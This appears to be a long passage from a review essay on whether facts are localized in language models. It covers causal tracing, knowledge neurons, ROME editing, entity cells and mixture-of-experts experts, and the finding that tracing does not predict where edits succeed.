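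Chen and colleagues got more direct evidence from an erasure experiment, in which they set to zero the weights of the neurons they had found for one wording. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA 3, the erasure scored 0.34 out of 1 on that wording and only 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. Erasing the neurons for all wordings of an inconsistent fact together raised the score on the other wordings to 0.40, but the score for leaving unrelated queries unaffected fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and perplexity on ordinary text doubled.

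They conclude that, for inconsistent facts, neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact, and that attention selects the neurons for each query. They call this query localization. As evidence for selection, they show that weakening the strongest attention scores lowers the activation of a query's own neurons much more than that of other neurons. That would probably happen whether or not attention selects the neurons, since attention supplies much of an MLP layer's input and the search had picked neurons that respond to that query.

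Chen and colleagues' remedy is evidence against a strict version of their conclusion. They ranked neurons by their average score across wordings, minus a penalty for variation, and erased the top ones. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA 3, erasing these neurons scored 0.30 on other wordings and 0.88 on unrelated queries, and perplexity rose by only 9%. So these facts apparently have some neurons that matter across wordings, and a search that handles each wording separately tends to miss them.

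It also matters where in the computation the neurons are. Dai and colleagues looked only at the blank, where BERT is about to produce the answer. Neurons there may help to finish one kind of sentence, so they could differ from wording to wording, much as the traced layer can shift with the rest of the sentence. The model could still get "Dublin" each time from a single association, stored in the same weights earlier in the computation.

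### Neurons for grammar

If the search finds whatever its prompts share, it should work for things that aren't facts. Niu and colleagues tried it on grammar, using sentence pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". They took 283 combinations of a noun with "this", "that", "these" or "those", and put each into 1,000 sentences. In BERT, the search found the same neuron for every combination with "these" or "those", and another neuron for most combinations with "this" or "that".

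Suppressing the plural neuron made BERT less likely to use "two", "both" and "several", although none of these words had been used to find the neuron. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often goes with plurals. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together and does not implement a grammatical rule.

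Suppressing the neurons also rarely changed which word BERT rated as more probable. In the main set of sentences, BERT gave the grammatical word the higher probability in 100% of cases before suppression and 94.8% afterwards, the largest drop in any set tested. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the new answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

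"What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?" concludes that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and that these don't amount to knowledge, partly because facts and grammar localize to similar neurons in the same layers and so may come from one mechanism. This is a weak reason to deny that facts are stored. A hard disk stores photographs and tax records in the same way, but it still stores both. What BERT learned about using "those" also had to be kept in its weights, and a key–value memory can hold both kinds of pattern. The grammar results do count against the narrower claim that finding a few influential neurons reveals a special store for facts.

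The weak effect on BERT's choices isn't decisive either. If many neurons contribute to an answer, the model can retain it without depending on any two of them. Niu and colleagues' own causal tracing suggests that facts and subject-verb agreement only partly share a mechanism. For facts in GPT-2 XL, the MLP layers' main effect came earlier than attention's on average, which is the usual order. For agreement, the MLP layers had their strongest effect at layers 30–35, after attention's peak at about layer 25. Niu and colleagues give more weight to the individual facts whose traces don't show the usual separation.

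### Synonyms, converses and consequences

Niu and colleagues have a stronger argument, based on what an edit fails to change. They made ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 7B and tested for two other changes that should follow. One test used 568 facts about people's fields of work. After changing the Greek philosopher Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics, for example, they checked whether the model now gave "linguist" a higher probability than "philosopher". The other test used 937 facts about capitals and checked the converse of each edited fact.

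| What the fact includes | Example of a passed test | Edits that pass |
|---|---|---|
| The edited sentence | "The capital of Canada is": "Rome" | 96–100% |
| A related word for the answer | "Anaxagoras is a": "linguist" | 52–58% |
| The converse | "Rome is the capital of": "Canada" | 24–34% |

The same editing method can thus look almost perfect or mostly unsuccessful, depending on where one draws the boundary of a fact.

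The test of converses is harsh. After an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model has to prefer Canada to Italy as the country whose capital is Rome, although nobody has edited anything about Italy. Editors usually want other facts about Rome to stay the same. A model edited with ROME should also fail the test because the edit attaches a new value to the key for "Canada", and a prompt that begins with "Rome" produces a different key. The model may store what is logically one fact as two associations, one for each direction. Failure would then show that the edit changed only one of them, not that the model stores no fact.

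The occupations are a fairer test because the subject stays the same. The edited layer receives nearly the same key for Anaxagoras in both sentences, yet in more than 40% of cases the model still ranked the old occupation above the new one. This suggests that many edits make a particular word likely without changing much else in what the model outputs about the person.

Researchers have also tested whether models update facts that follow from an edit. If an edit moves Watts Humphrey's studies from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should no longer say that he studied in Dublin. Niu and colleagues report that editing methods pass about 50% of such tests, compared with 90% for simple paraphrases. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe "superficial editing" in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, where a model passes the usual tests almost perfectly but remains prone to producing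 the original fact. They trace the problem partly to attention heads in later layers that still carry the old answer. In those cases, the edit seems to have added a new association without removing the old one.

For someone who wants to correct a model, a change to a fact should count only if it carries over to the fact's consequences, at least the obvious ones. A failure to carry over is harder to interpret as evidence about storage. The model may have worked out that Humphrey studied in Dublin from the name of the college, or it may have learned the city from a separate sentence in training. Changing the college should change the city only in the first case. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) say in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* that it is still unclear whether models answer such questions by reasoning or from memorized answers. Every fact also has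 endless consequences, and no person draws them all, so there is no natural cutoff for how many an edit must change, and it is more useful to report which ones it did change.

### Finding the subject or finding the fact

Causal tracing also has trouble separating a fact about a subject from the subject's identity. It adds noise only to the subject, so the model lacks information about which thing the sentence describes. Restoring any activation that identifies the Space Needle could bring back "Seattle", even if the model looks up the city somewhere else. The early site may instead be where the network works out what the subject is.

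Researchers describe the same tracing measurement in terms of either the fact or its subject. Hase and colleagues write that tracing estimates how much information about the fact each vector contains. Park and Jo use it to find where "subject information is processed en route to the prediction", and their description is closer to what the procedure does. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws a similar distinction, between concepts and propositions, for sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into interpretable features. A sparse autoencoder can find a feature for the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, but researchers would still have to find how the model combines "Australia" and "hot" into the proposition that Australia is hot.

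A small case study by Zhang, Yao and colleagues supports the rival reading. They traced three prompts about SMAP, a Japanese pop group. The first was about the country where the group was formed, the second about its language, which follows from the country, and the third about an unrelated fact, the type of group it was. Tracing identified much the same layers for all three. If tracing located whole facts, the results for the first two prompts should have resembled each other more than either resembled the third. They conclude that tracing seems to "just locate the area that is related to the entity itself".

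They also ran a larger comparison with a measure from *KLoB* (Ju and Zhang, 2023):

$$\text{RSim} = \max\left(\frac{\text{Sim}_{\text{cand}} - \text{Sim}_{\text{all}}}{1 - \text{Sim}_{\text{all}}},\ 0\right)$$

Here $\text{Sim}_{\text{cand}}$ is how much the traced layers overlap for related prompts, and $\text{Sim}_{\text{all}}$ is how much they overlap in general. The measure is 1 if related prompts give identical layers and 0 if their layers are no more alike than those of any other prompts. It stayed below 0.6 when they counted more than five layers, and they took this to mean that related and unrelated facts hardly differed. But a value somewhat below 0.6 could still reflect a fair amount of extra overlap, so this result is less clear than the SMAP example.

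Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found neurons that would fit the rival reading well. They reversed Dai and colleagues' design by holding the subject constant and varying the relation, with prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they looked for the MLP neuron that was most strongly and steadily active across the prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of 200 well-known people and places. The neuron for Barack Obama mostly stayed the same when his name was misspelled or rephrased, and some others stayed the same when the name was given as an acronym or in another language.

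Yona and colleagues call these neurons entity cells. Multiplying the activation of Obama's cell by −3 cut the model's recall of facts about him from 1 to 0.12 on their scale, but left recall about Trump at 0.996. Across all 200 entities, 131 cells had a similarly selective effect. They then replaced names with "X", gave that token the average vector for an entity, and switched on one cell. The right answer was among the model's five most likely tokens for 63% of 109 questions the model could answer when given the name, compared with 2% when they used another entity's cell.

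A neuron like this could produce a large tracing effect for every fact about Obama without containing any of them, much as a catalogue number leads to a book without containing its text. The experiments also don't rule out that the neuron writes some facts about him directly into the vector. The interventions are fairly strong, since multiplying by −3 does more than remove a neuron's contribution, and Yona and colleagues chose the strength of activation separately for each entity. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models.

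Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, traced 1,207 facts by adding noise to the words for the relation instead of the subject. The large effects moved to the relation tokens in the early layers and to attention in the middle layers at the last relation token. They conclude that models store relations and entities separately, and that attention holds much of the knowledge about relations.

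The shift follows largely from the design. Noise on "is in downtown" comes too late in the sentence to affect the vectors for the Space Needle, so restoring those vectors changes nothing and the early site at the subject has to disappear. Wei and colleagues' results do show that tracing follows whichever words the experimenter damages, much as one would expect on the rival reading. The late site necessarily appears in both versions.

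When Wei and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL from the relation side, the new answer came out in 99.99% of tests from that side but only 28% from the entity side. Edits from the entity side succeeded in 99.9% of tests from their own side and 96% from the relation side, although success on reworded prompts from the relation side was only 74%. Wei and colleagues had expected the two kinds of edit to be equivalent, since both concern the same triple. But changing how the model handles "Space Needle" affects a different set of sentences than changing how it handles "located in", even if both edits give the same answer in the sentence where both phrases occur. The triple is a convenient way to write a fact down, but the model's weights need not be divided up in the same way.

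### Separating the two readings

Tracing more prompts won't settle whether the early site holds facts or identifies subjects, because restoring the vectors at "Space Needle" recovers the information about both its city and its architect. To distinguish the two, an experiment has to change the weights and test several facts about the same subject.

An experimenter could choose subjects for which the model correctly gives, say, the city, architect, height and opening year, leaving out any whose name reveals an answer. They would then search the traced layers for a small set of existing weights that, when set to zero, removes "Seattle" but not the architect. Writing in a new answer wouldn't show where the old one was stored, because an edit can succeed in a layer that never held it. The decisive tests would use material that played no part in selecting the weights, such as new wordings of the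 question about the city, and the tower's height and opening year.

If the model can no longer give the tower's city under any wording but still gives its height and year, those weights hold something specific to that fact. If every set of weights that removes the city also removes the other facts about the tower, the layers are more likely to be identifying the subject. Repeating the search in layers with little tracing effect would show whether the traced layers are special. Asking about other buildings in Seattle would show whether the weights were related to the tower or just to the word "Seattle".

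Yona and colleagues' suppression experiment is a step in this direction, but it used only two questions per entity and started from neurons chosen for their steadiness across relations, which makes it more likely to find the subject. A full version might well give a mixed answer, with the first few layers identifying the tower and the next ones adding its city. That would fit Meng and colleagues' finding that clean vectors from low layers still need the later MLP layers.

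## Localized: three meanings and what each is opposed to

Suppose three researchers each report that the Space Needle's location is localized in layer 15 of a model. The first trained a probe that predicts "Seattle" from the layer's activations. The second changed those activations, and the model's answer changed. The third changed the layer's weights, and the model then said the tower was in Paris. These are claims of representational, causal and editable localization, respectively, and any one of them can be true when the others are false.

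Representational localization means that an observer can read the fact from a small part of the model. The usual evidence is a probe that receives only that part and gives the right answer on held-out examples. Its success shows that the information is available there, but it may also be available in many other places, since each layer passes on what earlier layers wrote. To show that the part is special, the researcher must also train the same kind of probe on other parts of the same size and find that it does clearly worse.

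Causal localization means that intervening on a small part of the model changes its answer. The researcher has to state whether the test was for sufficiency (restoring the part) or necessity (removing it). The intervention also has to leave the rest of the model's behaviour intact, because a model too damaged to produce English won't produce "Seattle", wherever the fact is.

Editable localization means that changing the weights in a small region changes the fact, as judged by a stated standard that covers paraphrases and unrelated facts as well as the edited sentence. A successful edit shows that the region is writable. To show that the region is better than others, a researcher has to try the same kind of edit elsewhere, with as many weights and as much optimization, and get worse results.

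GPT-2 XL has a simple case of representational localization without causal localization. After the last layer, the vector at "Needle" may still contain the tower's city, and a probe could then read it. But changing that vector can't affect the word that follows the prompt, because no attention layer remains to carry information from it to the end of the prompt. The neuron that Yona and colleagues found for Barack Obama is closer to causal localization without representational localization. Suppressing it removed most of the model's recall of facts about him, but its activation is a single number that mainly reflects whether the text is about Obama, so a probe trained on other people could hardly read his birthplace from it.

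Editable localization can hold without either of the other two kinds. For example, a rank-one edit could write a fact even into a matrix of zeros.

### Units and budgets

All three definitions refer to "a small part", which is vague until a researcher specifies a unit and how many units count as small. The unit could be a layer, a neuron, an attention head or a direction, which is a weighted sum of neuron activations with fixed weights. A fact may count as localized under one choice of unit but not under another.

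Imagine four neurons that describe a landmark by four properties. Let *c* be +1 if it is in Seattle and −1 if it is in Paris. Let *h* be +1 if it is over 100 metres tall, *a* be +1 if it dates from before 1900, and *d* be +1 if it has an observation deck, with −1 for "no" in each case. The activations are

$$n_1 = c+h+a+d, \qquad n_2 = c-h+a-d$$

$$n_3 = c+h-a-d, \qquad n_4 = c-h-a+d$$

The Space Needle then gives (2, −2, 2, 2) and the Eiffel Tower gives (2, −2, −2, −2). The city affects every neuron, but no single neuron reliably reveals it, and the first two have the same values for both towers. Adding up all four activations cancels everything except the city:

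$$n_1+n_2+n_3+n_4 = 4c$$

If all 16 combinations of properties are equally common, and an observer guesses whenever the evidence is balanced, the observer gets the city right this often:

| What the observer can read | Right about the city |
|---|---|
| One neuron | 69% |
| Two neurons | 75% |
| Three neurons | 94% |
| All four neurons | 100% |
| One direction, the sum | 100% |

The city is poorly localized if a researcher may pick only one neuron, but perfectly localized if they may pick one direction. Both descriptions are correct, but one direction isn't equivalent to one neuron, because specifying a direction takes four numbers here and 1,600 in the residual stream of GPT-2 XL. A researcher who may choose any direction also has far more chances of finding a match by luck than one who may choose any neuron, so testing on new examples matters more.

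Sparse autoencoders provide another kind of unit, the learned feature. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* describes a sparse autoencoder for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoder has 34 million features, of which only about 100 are active at a time, and just under half of the 34 million seem to be interpretable. A single feature may be enough to represent a concept that involves thousands of neurons. But researchers get the features by training a second network, and another training run or a different number of features could divide the same activations differently.

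### Experts as units

A mixture-of-experts model has a unit built in by design, the expert. Each layer has many of these small MLPs instead of a single large one, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 such layers with 128 experts each and uses eight per token. Mixtral 8x7B has 32 layers with eight experts each and uses two per token.

In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a traced layer's effect comes from one of its experts. They added noise to the subject of CounterFact prompts and restored the combined output of a layer's experts at the last token of the prompt. They measured the difference in logits between the true and the false object. For each model, they used 128 facts to select a layer and one frequently active expert in it, then tested both on another 128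 facts.

In Qwen3, restoring layer 44 raised the score by 0.90. Restoring only the contribution of expert 69 raised it by 0.46, about half as much, and 0.40 more than restoring other experts active in the layer. In Mixtral, restoring layer 19 raised the score by 0.46, but restoring the selected expert raised it by only 0.10, less than the other active expert did on average. Restoring the two experts the router had chosen raised the score more than restoring other pairs. So two models can give similar results when whole layers are restored and different results when single experts are.

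Even in Qwen3, expert 69 serves many facts rather than one, because the selection rule required it to be active for at least half of them. Its contribution differs from fact to fact, since inserting its contribution from another fact changed the score by −0.03 instead of +0.46. Layer 44 is close to the top of a 48-layer model, and the intervention was at the last token, where causal tracing usually finds its late site. The result therefore concerns a late step in producing answers, and Lu and colleagues note that their measurements don't identify storage.

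*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* looks for experts tied to individual questions. It asks a model the same question in up to 42 languages and compares the experts the model uses when it answers correctly with those it uses when it fails. It leaves out the lowest and highest layers and any experts that are prominent for many questions. It then switches off the experts found for a question, about 20 out of some 6,000, and asks the question again.

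GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, lost 48.0% of its correct answers this way, and Qwen3 lost 35.5%. Switching off the experts found for a different question removed about 7% of correct answers, and switching off random experts removed 4–5%. This is good evidence of causal localization, in the sense of necessity, for a fair share of the answers. It isn't evidence of sufficiency, because brief attempts to make the models use the same experts more did not help. The method can't be applied to a fact the model gets right in every language.

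The method caps experts at 25 per question, so the figure of "about 20" partly reflects that choice, just as the search for knowledge neurons was tuned to return a few per fact. A small share of a large model can also contain many weights. In Qwen3, the experts switched off for an average question contain over 75 million weights, roughly seven times as many as the matrix that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL.

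### Distributed, redundant and superposed

When researchers deny that a fact is localized, they may mean at least three different things:

| | Meaning | If one part is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed | The answer needs many parts together | The answer disappears |
| Redundant | Several parts are each enough | The answer survives |
| Superposed | The same parts serve many facts | Other answers suffer too |

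The differences matter to someone who wants to delete a fact. If the fact is distributed in this strict sense, destroying any one of its parts is enough. If it is redundant, every copy must be destroyed. If it is superposed on other facts, deleting it may be easy but will probably damage the others. A fact can have one or more of these properties. Ten neurons might serve a single fact, which would then be distributed but not superposed, or one neuron might serve ten facts.

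The older literature on neural networks often combines these ideas. In Hinton's (1986) definition, a pattern over many units represents each thing, and each unit helps to represent many things. Such networks also have a reputation for tolerating damage, which seems to contradict the claim that the answer needs all the parts. Both can be partly true. Reading the city perfectly requires all four neurons, but losing one lowers accuracy only to 94%, so the information is spread across them with some redundancy.

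The philosopher Tim van Gelder looked for what all these uses of "distributed" have in common, and LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarizes his 1991 analysis. In that analysis, taking up many units is too weak a criterion for a distributed representation, because it also fits a mental image spread over part of the brain. The stronger criterion is superposition, in which the same resources represent different items. This can mean several patterns of activity over one set of units, or several associations in one set of weights. By this definition, the four properties of a landmark are fully superposed, because every neuron takes part in representing all of them. Interpretability researchers often use "superposition" more narrowly, for networks that represent more features than they have neurons.

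Van Gelder acknowledged that superposition comes in degrees and depends on how one counts resources. For example, most of the experts that the cross-lingual method found for a question were unique to that question within the dataset. But a model with about 6,000 experts that can answer questions about far more than 6,000 facts must use each expert for many of them. Two facts could share an expert and still use different neurons inside it.

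Researchers at Anthropic divide "distributed representations" differently, into composition and superposition, and argue that there is a trade-off between them. In a compositional code, one neuron might respond to red and another to circles, so a red circle activates both. The representation of the object is spread over two neurons, although each neuron has only one meaning.

One way to diagnose these cases is to damage a network and see what it loses. Neuropsychologists have long used brain injuries similarly, inferring that two functions are separate when one patient loses an ability that another keeps. Martha Farah objected in 1994 that neural networks, which are supposedly distributed, can show the same selective losses. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone replied in 2005 that nobody had checked whether such networks really were distributed. In their test, as reported by LibreTexts, they removed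 each of the 16 hidden units of a network trained on a logic problem. Removing units with more local functions caused more severe and specific losses. This supports using selective losses as evidence of localization, though a single small network can't establish a general rule.

The cross-lingual experiment is less conclusive because it switched off all the experts for a question at once, so a lost answer could mean that the model needed all of them or only one. An answer that survived may have come through another route, such as the redundant recall paths that Hochman and colleagues describe, or the method may have picked the wrong experts. Two results suggest redundancy: answers that were right in more than 80% of languages were harder to remove, and in 3–4% of cases where the model had been wrong, switching off experts made it right.

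### The 1990 argument about discrete beliefs

Philosophers debated a similar question about minds before researchers traced facts in language models. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) asked whether a neural network could have beliefs in the ordinary sense. They argued that common sense treats beliefs as functionally discrete, meaningful states that help to cause behaviour and other beliefs. They call this combination propositional modularity.

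"Functionally discrete" means that a person can gain or lose one belief at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. One belief can also be active while another is idle. Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs, and either fact would show that the butler's alibi is a lie. Common sense assumes there is a fact about which one Clouseau reasoned from.

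To show what a network without such states would look like, Ramsey and colleagues trained one with 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output to classify 16 sentences as true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have fleas" (false). It learned all 16 and also classified "Cats have legs", which was not in its training data, as true. They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many weights, and no identifiable part of the second held the additional sentence.

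Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, lays out the argument in four steps:

1. The network has no discrete, identifiable parts that represent individual propositions.
2. Therefore, the representation of a particular proposition can't be said to play a causal role in what the network computes.
3. Common sense holds that particular beliefs do play causal roles on particular occasions.
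4. Therefore, if the best models of human thought are networks of this kind, common-sense psychology is false.

Ramsey and colleagues' conclusion is conditional on human memory working like their network, and they said it was too early to tell whether it does.

They answered several objections. One was that a belief might be the pattern of activation that a sentence produces in the hidden units. They replied that such a pattern exists only while the network processes the sentence, whereas beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it. The contrast is essentially between activations and weights. Another objection was that a belief might be the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. They replied that these dispositions can't be separated, so it makes no sense to say that one was active and another idle.

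They were less sure of their answer to the objection that the network might contain a hidden discrete code. They conceded that discovering one would seriously undermine their argument, but thought critics had to show that one was likely. Comparing two separately trained networks was a poor way to look for such a code, because networks that start from different weights can end up different throughout even if they learn the same sentences. A better test would change one sentence in a single network and check the others.

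Egan's main reply is that step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. A state can have its own causal role even if nothing at a lower level of description corresponds to it neatly. For example, the gene for sickle-cell anaemia has a distinct effect on the body, but the chemical structure that makes up the gene may have no special significance in biochemistry. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, attack the same step with a specific network, which they offer as a counterexample to the idea that when a set of units and connections is active, every representation it encodes must be active too.

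The four-neuron example illustrates this reply. Subtracting 2 from every activation gives (0, −4, 0, 0) and moves the Space Needle to Paris. The sum changes from 4 to −4, but the combinations that give the tower's height, age and observation deck stay the same. If a later unit responds only to the sum, the city affects the output but the other three properties don't, even though all four use the same neurons. The same can happen in weights. The rank-one edit in the earlier two-by-two example changed all four weights and moved the Space Needle to Paris, but it didn't change the Eiffel Tower's value.

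The 1990 argument fails whether its parts are neurons or directions, at least as a general claim about networks with shared neurons. If the parts in step 1 are neurons, step 1 is true of the example but step 2 is false. A defender could reply that the city is not distributed in this case because it has a direction to itself, but that counts directions as parts, which makes step 1 false. The 1990 network's tangled weights were therefore not enough to rule out a hidden code, though this doesn't show that the network had one.

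Language models give mixed results on this test. Some edits change one answer and leave most others alone, which looks like discreteness, but they often fail to change the answer's obvious consequences. Egan observes that ordinary beliefs aren't fully separate from one another. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that nobody can reach him by phone. An edit that changed exactly one sentence would therefore be more discrete than an ordinary change of belief, and so would imitate one rather poorly.

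### Information and use

The evidence for representational and causal localization also reflects two views of what makes an internal state represent something. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes them as information and use in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Under the information criterion, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, so one looks at what produces it. Under the use criterion, a state represents whatever it leads the system to act on, so one looks at its effects. A neuron that fires when a cat is in view meets the first criterion, and it meets the second if stimulating it makes the system look for cats.

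Chalmers argues that causal tracing relies almost wholly on how the model uses an activation, whereas probing relies on the information the activation carries. In causal tracing, an activation counts as representing the Space Needle's location because restoring it leads the model to output "Seattle", regardless of which inputs normally produce that activation.

Information alone is too easy to find to show that a network represents something. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, gives the toy example of a network that represents combinations of colour and shape. A linear probe could find "red" in it by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, even though the network has no feature for red as such. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) makes a similar point with a map of Toronto. The map carries information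 about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody would say it represents that ink, because that information plays no part in how anyone uses the map.

Yetman therefore combines the two criteria. An internal state *R* represents a feature *z* if it carries information about *z*, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to *z*, and *R* plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman regards these conditions as jointly sufficient, without insisting that each is necessary. The information can be measured as

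$$I(R,z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z)$$

where *H* is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. In the four-neuron example, the sum carries one bit about the city, which is all there is to know, and a single neuron carries about 0.22 bits. Either amount would pass a test that required only some information, so the result depends on the other conditions.

Chalmers describes an experiment with the board game Othello that satisfies both criteria. Researchers trained a network on the game and used probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white tiles. They then altered the activations so that the probes would read a black tile as white, and the network chose moves that suited the altered board. Lu and colleagues' control also adds a little information to causal tracing. Restoring an expert's contribution worked only when it came from the same fact, so the result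 reflects what produced the contribution as well as its effects.

The distinction also bears on whether the early site holds facts or identifies subjects, which evidence of use alone can't settle. Researchers could help tell these cases apart by training a probe to read cities from the vectors of other landmarks and then testing it on the Space Needle. The probe should find the city if the Space Needle's vector contains it in a form shared with other landmarks, but should do no better than guessing if the vector works only as a name for the tower.

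## Whether a traced site predicts where an edit succeeds

Meng and colleagues used tracing effects averaged over many facts to choose which layer ROME edits. This makes sense if a fact is easiest to change where the model keeps it. But facts differ a good deal in where their tracing effects peak, and an average can't show whether tracing predicts editing success for individual facts. Hase and colleagues therefore compared the two one fact at a time and found almost no relation between them.

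### Tracing and editing the same 652 facts

The experiments used GPT-J and about a tenth of CounterFact. A fact counted as known if the right object appeared within the first 36 tokens GPT-J generated, with the most likely token chosen at each step. GPT-J passed this test on 32.6% of the records, which left 652 facts.

For each fact and layer, Hase and colleagues restored five MLP layers at a time and took the largest tracing effect at any token, as a fraction of the probability that the noise had destroyed. They then used ROME to write in the false object from CounterFact, with separate edits at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score:

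$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}[\text{new}] - P_{\text{before}}[\text{new}]}{1 - P_{\text{before}}[\text{new}]}$$

If an edit raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.95, the increase is 0.93 out of a possible 0.98, so the edit scores about 0.95. An edit that changes nothing scores 0.

Across 652 facts, the correlation between tracing effects and rewrite scores at layer 6 was −0.13. If tracing found where a fact is stored and editing worked best there, facts with larger tracing effects at layer 6 should have had higher rewrite scores there. The true correlation probably lies between about −0.20 and −0.05, which would rule out a useful positive relation at that layer. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero, and Hase and colleagues emphasized that more than the negative sign at layer 6.

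They also pooled the edits from all layers and measured R², the share of the variation in rewrite scores that a statistical model could explain. R² was 0.947 with the choice of layer alone, 0.016 with the tracing effect alone, and 0.948 with both. The combined model fitted a separate slope for the tracing effect at each layer, so positive relations at some layers cancelling negative ones at others can't explain why the gain from adding tracing was so small.

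The result was also much the same in GPT-2 XL, on the ZSRE question dataset, with restoration windows of ten layers, and with the tracing effect measured only at the subject's last token, where ROME makes its change. Hase and colleagues also replaced tracing with a removal test, in which they set MLP outputs at the subject to zero in a clean run and measured how much the right answer's probability fell. This didn't predict edit success either, so the fact that causal tracing tests sufficiency rather than necessity doesn't fully explain the result.

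### Five kinds of edit

The standard edit and the tracing measurement differ in several ways. An edit makes the model give a false answer to an undamaged prompt, whereas tracing measures how far the true answer returns on a damaged one. Hase and colleagues wondered whether the link would appear if the editing task looked more like tracing. They compared five tasks, illustrated here with a prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid:

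- Error Injection, the standard task, raises the probability of a false answer such as "Sweden".
- Tracing Reversal raises the probability of whatever the model answers when noise hides the university's name.
- Fact Erasure lowers the probability of "Spain".
- Fact Amplification raises the probability of "Spain" further.
- Fact Forcing raises the probability of "Spain" while noise still hides the name.

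Fact Forcing has little practical use, but it has the same input and the same target as causal tracing.

They tried each task with four methods: ROME, MEMIT (which spreads a similar change over several layers), fine-tuning of one layer, and fine-tuning of five adjacent layers. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights step by step, here with a cap on how far any weight could move. A method that edited five layers could edit exactly the five that tracing had restored.

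In all twenty combinations, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation that the choice of layer already explained. These are the figures for the two methods that edit a single layer:

| Task | ROME: layer alone | ROME: tracing adds | Fine-tuning: layer alone | Fine-tuning: tracing adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | 94.7% | 0.1 | 75.6% | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | 29.4% | 1.5 | 6.7% | 0.0 |
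| Fact Erasure | 85.7% | 0.0 | 64.3% | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | 88.0% | 0.0 | 38.3% | 1.0 |
| Fact Forcing | 42.2% | 0.3 | 69.7% | 2.7 |

The largest gain, 3.2 points, came from fine-tuning five layers in Fact Forcing. Hase and colleagues attribute this weak link between tracing and edit success to the noisy input. The choice of target can't be responsible, because Error Injection, Tracing Reversal and Fact Amplification used different targets and gave similar results. The direction of the change can't be responsible either, because erasing and amplifying a fact gave similar results.

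The result for Fact Erasure is the most surprising, because removing "Spain" would seem to require knowing where it is more than adding "Sweden" would.

### How much was left to explain

ROME's rewrite scores averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. If nearly every edit succeeds, tracing can't predict which ones will, however well it finds the stored fact. The results from Hase and colleagues may therefore show that tracing is uninformative, or only that ROME is very powerful.

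The last layer accounts for most of the headline figure. An edit there can hardly work for any fact, because no attention remains to carry the change from the subject to the end of the prompt. The paper's error figures fit this. Predictions from tracing alone had a root-mean-square error of 0.315, which together with an R² of 0.016 implies a total variance of about 0.101. The choice of layer explains about 0.095 of that. If eight layers had the same average score and the ninth fell short by *d*, the variance between layers would be

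$$\frac{8}{81}\,d^2 \approx 0.095, \qquad d \approx 0.98$$

so edits at layer 28 must have scored close to zero. The 94.7% therefore mostly reflects the difference between a layer where ROME can't work and eight layers where it nearly always does. It says little about how the other eight compare, since their averages all lie between 96% and 100%.

Predictions from the layer alone missed by 0.02 on average, but their root-mean-square error was 0.073, which suggests that most edits scored very close to their layer's average while a few scored far lower. Tracing explained only about 2% of the variation that remained after accounting for the layer, so it probably would have helped little in identifying those few. That figure is consistent with the correlation of −0.13 at layer 6, whose square is 0.017.

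The choice of layer leaves little variation in ROME's rewrite scores for tracing to explain, but it leaves more in other results in the paper. When Hase and colleagues fine-tuned one layer for Error Injection, the choice of layer left 24.4% of the variation unexplained, and tracing explained less than a hundredth of that remainder. In Tracing Reversal with ROME, the choice of layer left about 70% unexplained, and tracing explained about a fiftieth of that.

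The paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts. It is a better test because success on those prompts depends much more on which fact is edited. For standard ROME edits, the layer explained 27.9% of the variation in this score, and adding tracing raised that to 30.3%. For MEMIT, the figure rose from 24.6% to 26.9%. The gain was less than 3 points for every combination of task and method.

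For standard ROME edits, layer and tracing together explained only 1.5% of the variation in the neighbourhood score, which tests for side effects, so even the choice of layer hardly affects this score. They explained 62.9% of the variation in the average of all three scores, of which tracing added 0.9 percentage points. The relation between tracing and this average was somewhat negative at most layers, so using tracing to choose where to edit would have given slightly worse results than ignoring it.

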